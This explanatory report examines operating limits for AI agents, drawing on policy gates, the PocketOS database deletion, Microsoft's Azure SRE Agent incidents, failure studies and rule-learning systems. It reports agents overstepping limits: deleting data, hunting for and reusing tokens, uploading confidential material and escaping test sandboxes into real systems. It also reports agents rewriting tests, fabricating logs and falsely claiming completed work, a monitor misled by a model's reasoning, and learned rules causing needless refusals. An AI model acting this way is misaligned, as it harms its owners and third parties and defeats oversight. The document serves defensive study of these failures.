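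*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions along the direction of travel. But no rule can protect a car that others have boxed in, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues promise zero accidents only if every driver follows RSS. They handle sensing errors separately and leave values such as braking rates to discussion with regulators. In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024), Schneider, Reich and colleagues argue that such physical rules are not enough alone, because they leave out what is known about how road users interact.

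Few of an agent's actions follow equations like those for braking. David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, suggested a compromise for such systems in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (2018). He starts from the problem that having a person approve every decision removes much of the reason for automating it. A provable envelope such as RSS avoids this, but only where the system's dynamics are fully known. A circuit breaker works without that knowledge but gives much weaker assurance. A stock exchange, for example, can halt trading when a price moves too far, whatever the reason. Claude Code's rule of stopping after three blocked actions in a row is also a circuit breaker.

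In Manheim's dynamic safety envelope, the system decides for itself within limits that depend on current conditions. Other software monitors those conditions for changes, and people revise the limits at a pace they can manage. In his example, a program bans accounts for spreading automated propaganda, and an opponent could craft messages that train it to ban innocent users. If a detector finds that the pattern of messages has shifted, the program can stop, or leave the new data out of its training, until a person has reviewed the change.

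Manheim knew of no such system in 2018 and called the idea a stopgap. Schneider and colleagues have since developed parts of a similar scheme for vehicles and other machines. In their scheme, the machine assesses its current risk instead of always assuming the worst case.

In a simple version for the storage agent, the host could stop accepting new labels if users suddenly ask for many more volumes back, until the owner has looked into it. An adjustment that only tightens the limit keeps the loss within the calculated maximum. If the software could also raise the limit above that maximum, the owner would be relying on its detector to notice every dangerous change.

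### Enforcing a written policy

Many companies already have written policies that they could turn into limits. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that does this for tool calls. A language model reads the policy once and proposes rules, each with a condition and a list of the tools it applies to. Ordinary software checks the rules, and a gate then applies them to every call without using a model. The gate relies only on tool results and the user's messages, so the agent can't get past it by claiming that the user has agreed.

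The checking step was essential. The model turned a sentence about authenticating the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it. When the researchers switched off the checks, 8 of 14 rules for an airline and 3 of 5 for a shop could not work.

When the gate was tested in simulated customer service, the share of the agent's changes that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% at the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% at the shop. Violations were counted using a separate set of handwritten rules. Each of the gate's decisions took about three microseconds. Compiling the airline's policy took 40 model calls, which cost about a dollar with a commercial model.

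With the gate, the airline agent made only a third as many changes but completed 48% of its tasks instead of 39%. That difference could be due to chance, although the improvement in completing the same task two, three or four times in a row was statistically significant. A forbidden change often ruins the task as well as breaking the policy, so blocking it gives the agent another try. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports the same effect with small handwritten checks. At the shop, task success did not clearly change.

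Most of the remaining violations involved parts of the policy that the rules did not cover. The model had drawn rules from only 6 of the 8 sections in the airline's policy and 8 of the 12 in the shop's. An audit also found four false blocks, in which the rules refused cabin changes that the airline's policy allowed.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that run arbitrary commands, whose effects are hard to predict from their text. The system runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records what the command reads, writes and tries to send. It applies the changes to the real file system only if the policy permits them all.

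| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy added to its instructions | 89.2% | 3.5% |

These figures count whole runs, so they are not comparable with the 0.4% of single actions that Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocked. They also overstate how well Tether works, because the researchers left out runs it couldn't fully trace, such as those involving databases, and attacks that are harmful only because of what the agent's actions mean. The perfect score therefore applies only to harms that the policy could express. The researchers also had to write 24 rules and specify the sensitive files and permitted destinations for each task.

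### Harm that depends on meaning and consent

Yu and colleagues also tested their gate against attacks hidden in the material an agent reads. For most tools, the rules allowed the agent to act only on targets the user had named. This stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also stopped some legitimate work. With no attack present, the share of tasks completed fell by 5 percentage points in travel booking and 8 in banking, though differences that small could be chance. In the workplace messaging app Slack, it fell by 76 points, from 90.5% to 14.3%.

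Slack users often ask an agent to act on something it has to find first, such as summarising an article that a colleague posted and sending the summary to the team. An attacker also wants the agent to act on something it finds, so the rule can't block one without blocking the other. The banking rule was looser and allowed payments to anyone in the account's history. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the attacker's text prompted the agent to pay one of these recipients. The recipient's account number doesn't show whether the user wanted the payment.

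A model can take meaning into account, but it may misjudge what the user has agreed to, as happened in most of the auto mode misses Anthropic examined. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a forced overwrite of the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The word "unused" poses the same problem for the storage agent. Software can check when a program last read a volume, but not whether anyone will need it. The owner can require the relevant employee to confirm the deletion of a specific volume by name, and can limit the damage from any remaining mistakes.

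### Harmless steps that combine

A limit applied to each action separately can miss harm that builds up over several steps. In an example from Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website. It then copies a confidential inventory into the report, which is also harmless because the file stays on the same computer. When it runs the upload command again, it leaks the inventory. The two upload commands are identical, so a limit based only on the command must allow both or block both.

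Tether solves this by attaching a label to the confidential file. The label follows the data when the agent copies it, through any number of intermediate files, and Tether blocks the second upload. The method causes some false blocks. If the agent searches every file in a folder, Tether treats the confidential ones as read and may block what the agent does next. Tether stopped 74 harmless runs, 17 of them because of reads of sensitive files.

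Suppose the storage agent's owner later lets it clear out old backups too. Deleting either a volume or its backup is harmless while the other exists. If the agent deletes one and then the other a week later, it destroys the data without taking a step that looked dangerous. To prevent this, the host must track the remaining copies and protect the last one. If two agents share the work, the record must cover both. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a policy language that can track such dependencies across agents.

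### Hazards nobody listed

Limits worked out in advance protect least against hazards that nobody thought of. Rueß and Burton argue that designers can't specify the right behaviour for every condition in an open environment, partly because the conditions change. Blocking every action that isn't explicitly permitted helps, but an agent can still use a permitted action in an unexpected way.

Microsoft met several such cases with its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. Sanchit Mehta, an engineering manager at the company, describes its first year in use in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (2026). He reports four incidents, none of which involved an attacker:

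- When its access token for GitHub expired, the agent studied its own source code, rebuilt the login process and got a researcher to complete it. It then stored the new credentials for reuse.
- The agent had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
- During an investigation, it came across a password in a customer's code. It repeated the password in its report and also stored it in its own memory, adding a reminder not to use it.
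- It was supposed to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent went ahead because the situation resembled an earlier one in which the shutdown had been safe.

Microsoft had already used narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval, but Mehta concludes that "restriction is only half the answer". He argues that a person who must approve every meaningful action is still operating the system one click at a time. Microsoft therefore moved the controls out of the agent's reach. The agent can do as it likes inside an isolated virtual machine, which has no access to the outside network by default. A separate program adds the real credentials to approved requests, so the agent never holds them. The requester's role determines which tools and data are available. Microsoft is also building a guard that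 would let low-risk changes proceed without approval, based on the operation, its target and the evidence for it.

Most of these measures restrict the agent's surroundings, and they can also stop hazards that nobody has listed. A network that refuses unknown destinations would have blocked the screenshot upload even if no engineer had thought of text-recognition services. Such restrictions would not have prevented the shutdown, because the agent had the authority it needed. An STPA analyst might have caught that case by asking what happens when a safety check is unavailable.

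The controls have also had gaps. In one case, the agent could still carry out a blocked action through another route. In another, an outside tool server could expand what it offered after Microsoft approved it.

Mehta gives no failure rates and doesn't compare the agent before and after the changes, and Microsoft sells the product. His account is good evidence that an agent can get around controls within its reach without any malicious intent, but it can't show how much harm the new design prevents or that the planned guard would be safer than human approval. Microsoft still requires a person to approve every change the agent makes and blocks deletions, though the agent may read freely.

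Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026), a product announcement, says the agent has handled more than 1.5 million incidents within the company and resolved up to half of them without human intervention. The announcement doesn't explain how this fits with the approval rule, though some incidents may need only a diagnosis. The figure also doesn't show how many of those resolutions were correct.

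## What can recorded failures show about where limits belong?

Recorded failures can show an agent's owner what kinds of harm are possible and which safeguards didn't stop them. They are much weaker evidence of how often harm occurs, because most records leave out the runs that went well and the failures that nobody noticed. The owner still needs them to correct her risk analysis, because assessments made before an incident can greatly underestimate how likely it is, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

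### From an incident to a limit

ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), guidelines from a European association of safety specialists, divides learning into reporting, analysis, planning a correction, carrying it out and monitoring whether it works. An organisation that skips any of these hasn't learned from the incident. For an agent's operating limits, the work looks like this:

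1. Reconstruct the events in order, from logs of what the agent and other systems did.
2. Separate the trigger, which set off the harm, from the enabling conditions, which let the trigger do so much damage.
3. Decide which class of events the incident belongs to.
4. Choose a barrier, such as an operating limit, that would stop the whole class.
5. Check later that the barrier covers every route to the harm and still works.

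Many accident investigations stop at the immediate cause. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, compared blaming human error to "saying that falls are due to gravity" (Human Factors 101, *Remembering Trevor Kletz*, 2020). *Accident investigation*, an article from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, cites a report that gave human error as both the immediate cause and the root cause. *Addressing the Problems of Root Cause Analysis* (Embrey and Henderson, 2004) discusses a survey of UK industry and reports that only a small proportion of companies systematically addressed underlying causes.

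According to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, telling people to take more care fails because nobody is careless on purpose, and it only distracts from changing the design. The equivalent with an AI agent is to conclude that the model made a mistake and add a warning to its prompt.

Choosing the class is harder, and people often choose one that is too narrow. After the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, England, chemical companies began to review plant modifications in advance, and soon process changes too. But they took several decades to see that organisational changes also needed review, according to Kletz (2003) in *The Management of Organisational Change*.

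Adding a separate rule after every incident creates its own problems. In *The Imperfections of Accident Analysis*, Macleod describes managing a hazardous site where each investigation produced so many recommendations that they threatened to crowd out existing good practice. Each extra rule may also block an agent from doing things it should be allowed to do, so one barrier that covers a class of failures is usually better than ten that each cover a single case.

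OHS Insider's *Why do big companies continue to make the same safety mistakes* summarises a study that found a serious error pushes a company toward safety, but the effect fades. A limit written into software can stay in place after the people who remember the incident have left. But if nobody recorded the reason for the limit, a later engineer may notice only the legitimate actions it blocks and remove it.

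### Near misses

Investigators can learn from near misses without the harm of an accident, and near misses are more common. For each one, the investigator should ask what prevented the harm. If a barrier did, the near miss is evidence that the barrier works, but if it was luck, the near miss exposed a gap as serious as one revealed by an accident.

The storage agent's 100-day delay turns most of its mistakes into near misses, which cost about $250 each instead of up to $5,000. Suppose employees reclaim 12 of the 60 volumes the agent labels in a month, and 9 of the 12 belong to the finance department. The owner could then require the department's approval before the agent labels any more finance volumes.

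People can also draw the wrong conclusion from near misses. London Underground had about twenty escalator fires a year from 1958 to 1987 and called them "smoulderings". None had killed anyone, so people came to believe that none could become serious. In November 1987, a fire at King's Cross station killed 31 people.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The AI Incident Database gives the date as 24 April 2026.

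Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave the hosting company Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both have an interest in who is blamed, but they agree on most of the sequence of events.

The agent was working on a routine task in a test copy of the system when it ran into a problem with a credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway. In an unrelated file, it found a token that PocketOS had created for managing web domains, and used it to send a single deletion command. The volume held the live database. Railway's software carried out the command at once, and the deletion took nine seconds. The volume's backups seemed to disappear too.

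Crane spent the next day helping rental companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, because the newest backup he could restore was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

Abdelwahab writes that the customer later got all its data back and that Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters, but he doesn't specify which copy it restored. Crane's post predates the recovery. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, lists "significant data loss", which could lead anyone relying on that entry alone to think the loss was permanent.

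The two accounts conflict over the token. Crane says that all Railway tokens carry full authority. Abdelwahab says that a customer can restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, but that this one had the broadest scope and the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Even a narrower token might not have saved the data, because the restrictions he describes limit which projects a token can access, not which operations it can perform. A token for the live site's domains might still have been able to delete the site's database.

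Crane also asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but a model's later explanation may not describe what led to the action. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic regrets making a similar mistake with other incidents that year, when it made strong claims about what its models believed based only on what they had written.

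### A narrow limit and three broader ones

If the agent's explanation is right, the trigger was a wrong guess. Four conditions turned it into a disaster: the agent could access a token, the token had far more authority than its purpose required, the deletion took effect immediately, and the backups were deleted along with the volume. If any one of these had been absent, the same guess would have done much less harm.

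The narrowest response is to forbid the deletion command. The table compares it with limits aimed at the enabling conditions.

| Limit | Effect on the PocketOS deletion | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the volume deletion command | The command fails | The agent destroys the data another way, such as by emptying the database's tables |
| Token that can only manage domains | Railway refuses the command | The agent finds a different token |
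| 48-hour delay on every deletion | The owner restores the volume | The agent overwrites data, or nobody notices the deletion for two days |
| Separate backups | The owner restores a recent copy | The service goes down, and data newer than the backup is lost |

Crane called for tokens with narrower authority, separate backups, published recovery times, and confirmation steps that an agent can't complete itself. Above all, he wanted limits enforced outside the prompt, because Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own rules had already prohibited the agent from taking destructive actions unasked.

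Railway has since applied a 48-hour delay to deletions through its programming interface and delayed the deletion of backups too. An earlier post by Abdelwahab, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes how the company had already introduced such a delay for whole projects and then for volumes. Destructive changes in the dashboard that people use also required an administrator. But the code in the post deleted a volume immediately unless the request specified a delay, and the older interface that the agent used never delayed deletions. Railway could have found this gap by listing every route to a deletion and trying each one on an empty volume.

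An owner who learns from this incident should use the same kind of limit but choose a number that suits their own system. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a limit of 48 hours would have been ample. The storage agent's owner needs 100 days, because a program may read the accounts only once a quarter.

### What 547 failures have in common

A collection of failures can show which kinds recur. *What Breaks When LLMs Code* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) starts from 16,586 GitHub issues (reports posted by users) about 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues might describe a safety failure, which left 789. Three people then read those and confirmed 547, after removing setup errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs. The study covers unintended harm during normal work, not attacks.

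The reviewers sorted the failures into categories, and a failure could belong to several. On two trial samples, the two additional reviewers agreed almost perfectly with the lead author. These were the most common categories:

| What the agent did | Failures | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destroyed data, code or system files | 134 | 24.5% |
| Bypassed an access control | 100 | 18.3% |
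| Lost track of earlier instructions or the state of the project | 89 | 16.3% |
| Claimed, without evidence, to have done something | 86 | 15.7% |
| Fabricated evidence, such as a test log | 53 | 9.7% |

The reviewers also rated severity on a five-point scale. They rated 150 failures critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm, and 176 high, meaning severe harm that took extensive work to repair. Together these were 60% of the total. Data loss occurred in 170 cases and financial loss in 48.

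The 221 broken instructions are strong evidence against relying on a ban in the prompt. The false claims and fabricated logs are a reason not to accept an agent's own report that it stayed within a limit. Al Hasan and Biswas recommend that tools check such reports against the commands the agent ran and the files it changed.

A rare kind of failure can still justify a limit. Only two failures involved buying too much computing capacity. In one, a developer asked an agent to set up a small dataset on Microsoft's cloud, and the agent chose a database that cost $375 a month. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. A $50 monthly cap on new services would have stopped the purchase on the first day.

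In a near miss also included in the collection, an agent relied on eight-day-old notes, wrongly concluded that a website's login system was broken, and proposed deleting and rebuilding working code. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest requiring agents to check the current state before any high-impact change. The storage agent's owner had already arrived at a similar limit without an incident. Her host refuses deletions based on an old list.

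### Anthropic's incident log

A company's internal records can include failures that never become public. Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. In one, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. In another, an agent tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic adapted entries from the log to show what Claude Code's auto mode should block:

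| Situation | What the agent tried | Reason to block it |
|---|---|---|
| A user asked it to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of code | Deleting a batch of them from the shared server | The request was vague and the deletion irreversible |
| A login failed partway through a task | Searching files and settings for other tokens | Those tokens might be for a different task |
| A user asked it to cancel "my job" | Deleting the job with the closest name | The job could belong to someone else |
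| It wanted to share a script for debugging | Posting the script to an outside website | The script might be confidential |
| A check failed before a software release | Retrying with the check switched off | The release could damage shared systems |

None of these reasons depends on a particular branch, token or job. The classifier's default policy has more than twenty blocking rules in four broad groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or affecting other people. Choosing groups like these takes judgement, which is one difficulty for software that turns failures into rules automatically.

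The search for other tokens is the same kind of failure as the PocketOS deletion. Al Hasan and Biswas found a similar case, in which an agent hit an authorisation error, searched the developer's computer for credentials and sent them to an outside service. With three separate records, this looks like a recurring pattern rather than a quirk of one company's setup. But all three agents ran Anthropic's models, so the pattern may be less common with other companies' models.

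### The runs that nobody counted

Of the 16,586 GitHub issues, 547 (3.3%) described a safety failure. The researchers can't calculate how often agents fail from these figures, because GitHub doesn't record how many runs went well.

Failure counts can't show which tasks are riskier without the number of times each task was run. Bug fixing and setup accounted for more than 65% of the reported failures, but they could still be less likely to fail than other tasks if they were run much more often. For example, if 100,000 runs produced 100 failures, and bug fixing and setup accounted for 80,000 of those runs and 65 of the failures, they would fail about 0.8 times per thousand runs. That is less than half the rate for all other tasks, which would fail 1.75 times per thousand runs.

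Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they can't estimate the probability of failure for any task, so their counts can't establish their conclusion that the risk of catastrophic failure rises directly with an agent's autonomy. The counts also can't show whether failures became more likely over time. The monthly count of tagged failures roughly doubled between June and July 2025, but that may be because more people started using the tools.

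The storage agent's owner can avoid this problem by logging every deletion, including the harmless ones. If three of 30 deletions were wrong, the failure rate would be 10% and the average loss would be up to $500 per deletion. If three of 3,000 were wrong, the rate would be 0.1% and the average loss up to $5.

### The failures that nobody reported or noticed

People often have reasons not to report a failure, such as fear of blame. In a speech reported in Envirotec's *Opportunity knocks* (2025), the engineer Judith Hackitt described how legal privilege can keep the details of accidents private. Companies may also fix problems internally, so public GitHub issues probably underrepresent corporate use. Users are more likely to report a severe failure than a trivial one, so the 60% rated high or critical is probably higher than the share among all failures.

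Failures that nobody notices go unreported. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests and searched their records for similar cases. It eventually found four incidents. In each, a Claude model in a test that should have been offline reached the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems.

The first search covered 141,006 test runs and found three of the incidents within a day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. The search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and it missed a batch containing the fourth incident, which had gone undetected since January. Anthropic came across the batch in August while preparing material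 for METR, an independent evaluator.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

This is much better evidence than the first search provided, but four known incidents are a small test of a detector. A search that detects only half of such incidents would still have a one in sixteen chance of finding all four. The initial scan also looked only for internet access, so it wasn't designed to find an agent that deleted files on an isolated machine.

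A reviewer can also miss failures either by reading the model's reasoning or by ignoring it. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on transcripts of the first three incidents. In the most serious one, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had written that the systems were simulated and the monitor treated that claim as true. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. But in another incident, the monitor would probably have raised no alarm if the model hadn't written that it had caused harm.

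Detection also affects the 17% miss rate Anthropic reported for auto mode. The test used 52 dangerous actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. Users approve 93% of permission requests, so some dangerous actions may have gone through without anyone objecting. The 17% rate applies only to the kind of action that people notice.

An owner who knows what share of failures she detects can correct her count:

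**estimated failures = recorded failures ÷ share detected**

If the storage agent's owner knows of four wrong permanent deletions in a month, she has apparently lost up to $20,000 of her $50,000 budget. But if people notice only 40% of such mistakes, there were probably about ten, enough to use up the whole budget. She could estimate the share people notice by planting wrong deletions of test volumes in the log and counting how many the reviewers find. This estimate would be too high if the planted mistakes were easier to spot than real ones.

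### The hazards that have not happened yet

A record of failures contains only the combinations of events that have already occurred. Before 24 April, PocketOS had no deletion like this one in its history, although the token and the immediate deletion route already existed. T2 Laboratories was in the same position after running 174 batches without setting off the second reaction.

Other organisations' records can fill some of the gaps. Anthropic began its search because of an incident at OpenAI and has since added tests based on both companies' incidents. Its earlier tests had never combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the environment was real or simulated. Anthropic expects that other gaps remain.

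## Can software turn failure records into working limits?

Software can turn records of an agent's failures into rules that make similar failures less common. In published tests, such rules have cut failures by roughly half. But some rules also stopped harmless work, and the evidence on whether they prevent unfamiliar failures is mixed. Many rules are only instructions, which an agent may ignore. An owner can use the software to draft limits, but still has to test them on harmless tasks and find a way to enforce them.

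### From 461 failures to 15 rules

*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2027) describes a system that writes rules for coding agents. Dai and Wang started from 642 documented failures, set aside 100 tasks for testing, and used 461 failures from 282 other tasks to create the rules.

For each failure, the software records the situation, the wrong action, the outcome, the evidence in the log and the stage of the work. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug without changing the tests. A test fails, and the agent rewrites the test so that it passes. The software turns this into a rule with five fields:

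| Field | Purpose | Rule from the example |
|---|---|---|
| When | The situation the rule covers | The task is to fix the code, and a test exposes the bug |
| DoNot | The forbidden action | Change the test to get past the failure |
| Unless | An exception | The user asked for a correction to the test |
| Instead | A safe way to continue | Fix the code and run the test again |
| ApplyAt | The stage of the work | Changing the project and checking the result |

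The Unless field keeps the rule from banning all edits to tests, and the Instead field gives the agent a way to finish the task. The software replaces details such as file names with general terms only if the rule would still apply in the same situations.

Next, it merges the rules. It removes duplicates, and it folds a specific rule into a general one only if the general rule doesn't restrict any additional legitimate work. If two rules give different responses to what looks like the same action, it keeps both or narrows the conditions for each. This reduced the 461 findings to 15 rules.

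The rules are grouped into five types of work, such as running commands or changing files. Before using a tool, the agent picks the group that fits its instruction and loads the relevant rules into its prompt. One rule requires it to preview exactly which files a command will affect. Nothing stops the agent if it ignores a rule, so these rules are as weak as any other ban in a prompt.

### What the rules changed

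Dai and Wang tested the rules on the 100 tasks they had not used to write them. Claude Code, running Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without. Each task included one planted problem, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. Three reviewers read all 600 logs.

| Outcome | Without rules | With rules |
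|---|---|---|
| The agent did something abnormal | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| It handled the planted problem correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| It completed all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| It refused or skipped legitimate work unnecessarily | 0% | 19.3% |
| Full success | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Abnormal behaviour includes going beyond the task, damaging the project and reporting results that the log doesn't support. Full success means the agent did nothing abnormal, handled the planted problem correctly and finished the rest of the work.

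The drop in completed work could be due to chance, but the rise in unnecessary refusals is too large to be. The reviewers judged that the rules prevented an abnormal action in 129 of the 300 runs. In 29 of those 129, the agent also left harmless work undone. In another 25 runs, the rules prevented nothing abnormal and only kept the agent from doing some of the work. Dai and Wang think the main remaining problem is that the agent tends to give up too early after a rule applies, instead of continuing safely.

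Because the problems were planted, the 69% figure doesn't show how often the agent fails in ordinary work. Ordinary tasks would probably involve fewer failures for the rules to prevent, and perhaps fewer refusals too. The experiment didn't include any, so it doesn't show whether the rules would be worth having for such tasks.

The reviewers could also tell which runs used the rules, because the rules appeared in the logs. The reviewers agreed closely, but they could still have shared a bias. Every test run used the same software project, Click, so the results may not apply to projects organised differently.

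### Rules that are too broad

A single failure is consistent with many possible rules, and software often produces one that is too narrow or too broad. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) had the language model GPT-5 write rules for detecting accidents caused by a simulated household robot. A rule about putting a metal fork in the microwave misses other dangerous objects, while a rule that the microwave may cause a fire also flags harmless cooking. Failure records alone can't show which rule is best, because a rule that blocked everything would have prevented every recorded failure.

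The software therefore needs harmless cases to test against. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, used such cases to test rules for an AI seller that negotiates with buyers. Whenever the seller broke policy, a language model proposed a new rule. The researchers then ran the seller with and without the rule, against three simulated buyers who tried to cause violations and three ordinary ones. To pass, a rule had to intercept at least one action, leave no violations and block no additional safe steps. It also had to either block more violations than before or not reduce the number of successful sales.

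Only three of the 26 candidate rules passed. All three protected private data, for example by blocking promises to reveal payment details. The researchers then tried the rules on new buyers, with Alibaba's Qwen model as the seller:

| Rules added to the fixed limits | Hostile negotiations with a violation | Ordinary negotiations with a false block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 0% |
| All 26 candidates | 28.9% | 13.3% |
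| The three that passed | 31.1% | 0% |

Adding the 23 rejected rules prevented few extra violations and caused false blocks in ordinary negotiations. With Claude as the seller, using all 26 rules left violations in 30.6% of hostile negotiations, compared with 25.0% for the three accepted rules, and caused false blocks in 16.7% of ordinary ones, compared with none for the three.

The samples are small. The 13.3% is six of 45 negotiations, and the difference from zero could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues also gave the seller deliberately weak instructions, so a seller with normal instructions would probably commit fewer violations for the rules to prevent. Even the three approved rules blocked ten safe steps in the hostile negotiations with Qwen.

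A test on only three ordinary buyers can also miss that a rule is slightly too broad. A rule that wrongly interferes with one ordinary negotiation in five has a 51% chance of passing (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). With 30 ordinary buyers, its chance would be about 0.1%. The storage agent's owner can easily run a test of that size by applying a proposed rule to her log of past deletions and counting how many harmless ones it would have stopped.

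A new control can also cause failures of its own. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) analyses one developer's record of 118 failures by coding agents. To stop agents from editing out-of-date copies of files, the developer set up a program that regularly fetched the latest versions. But the program also ran while agents were working, so it set aside their unfinished edits and then re-applied them.

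Learned rules also depend on who decided what counts as a failure. *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that revises an agent's prompt, rules, memory and tool permissions after failures. In one learning task, a user asks the agent to download the best note-taking app to a phone. Under the task's safety standard, the agent should leave installation to the user, so the system learned to recommend apps but never install them. An owner who wants her agent to install apps would consider that rule a false block.

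### Waiting for enough evidence

Another way to avoid bad rules is to wait until several cases support them. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a guardrail that allows or refuses an agent's actions. Users report the guardrail's mistakes, and at the end of each day a language model drafts up to three general rules from the new reports. The software counts the cases that confirm or contradict each rule.

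A simple success rate would be misleading here. A rule that was right the only time anyone checked it scores 100%, the same as one that was right 20 times out of 20. LiSA instead treats the rule's true reliability as an unknown number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely at first. After s confirmations and c contradictions, the likely values follow a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion:

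**reliability ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)**

The software then takes the 5% quantile of this curve, which is the value that the true reliability has only a 5% chance of falling below. If there are no contradictions, this equals 0.05 to the power 1 ÷ (s + 1):

| Confirmations, with no contradictions | 5% quantile |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.87 |

LiSA uses a rule once this value reaches 0.55. That takes five confirmations with no contradictions, seven with one contradiction, or about 15 with five contradictions. The threshold is modest, since a rule that was wrong in five of 20 cases can pass. When a rule passes, the software only adds it to the guardrail's prompt, and the guardrail's model still makes the decision.

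LiSA also writes narrower rules for situations where similar cases need opposite answers. For example, colleagues can usually share information about routine work, but they can share a client's insurance details only with someone who needs to know them. The software finds groups of similar cases that include both allowed and refused actions, then writes one rule for what to allow and another for what to refuse. These local rules don't have to pass the evidence test.

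Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use on three sets of test cases about privacy and harmful requests. The guardrail received feedback only on its mistakes. The table shows its final F1 score, which reflects both false blocks and misses and is 1 for a perfect guardrail. For the last column, the researchers reversed a fifth of the users' corrections at random.

| Version | All reports correct | 20% of reports wrong |
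|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Full LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |
| Without the evidence test | 0.959 | 0.854 |
| With a simple success rate as the test | Not reported | 0.883 |
| Without local rules | 0.931 | Not reported |
| Without either | 0.925 | Not reported |

When every report was correct, the evidence test hardly changed the average but made repeated runs more consistent. The local rules mattered more. But when a fifth of the reports were wrong, removing the evidence test eliminated almost two-thirds of the improvement over no learning.

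Random errors are easier to handle than the errors real users are likely to make. If five people in one department complain about the same inconvenient limit, LiSA could count their complaints as five separate confirmations that the limit is wrong, even if it is right.

The count also starts with the reports that led to the rule, and it includes reports about unrelated matters if their correct answer matches what the rule recommends. If a day's reports include five actions the guardrail should have refused and none it should have allowed, any new rule that recommends refusing starts with five confirmations and can pass the test before anyone has tried it on a new case. An owner could fix this by counting only later cases to which the rule applies.

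The storage agent's owner should also require less evidence to tighten a limit than to loosen it. Because a miss harms her far more than a false block, she could reasonably adopt a blocking rule after a single confirmed loss. LiSA supports separate thresholds for rules that block actions and rules that allow them, but Kim and colleagues haven't shown how well this works in practice.

### What a held-out test proves

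A learned rule may prevent only the kind of failure that produced it. Xiao and colleagues built AIR, which uses handwritten rules to check for an accident after each step an agent takes. If AIR finds one, the agent limits the damage and then writes a new rule to block similar plans. In one example, an agent copied a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. The new rule blocked any plan to copy files from system directories into users' folders.

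Xiao and colleagues ran three rounds of tasks with each of three agents. In the first round, before it had any learned rules, the household robot had 67 accidents in its 100 tasks. It had five in the second round and two in the third, by which time it had 11 rules. An agent that writes and runs code went from 54 incidents to six and then none.

However, the researchers appear to have used the same tasks in every round, so the results are good evidence that the rules prevent repeat accidents but weak evidence that they prevent new ones. AIR also can't learn from an accident that its handwritten checks miss.

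The results don't show how many harmless plans the new rules blocked, either. In a separate test of 50 harmless household tasks, such as putting a potato in the microwave, AIR never mistook a harmless outcome for an accident, but that test didn't measure blocked plans.

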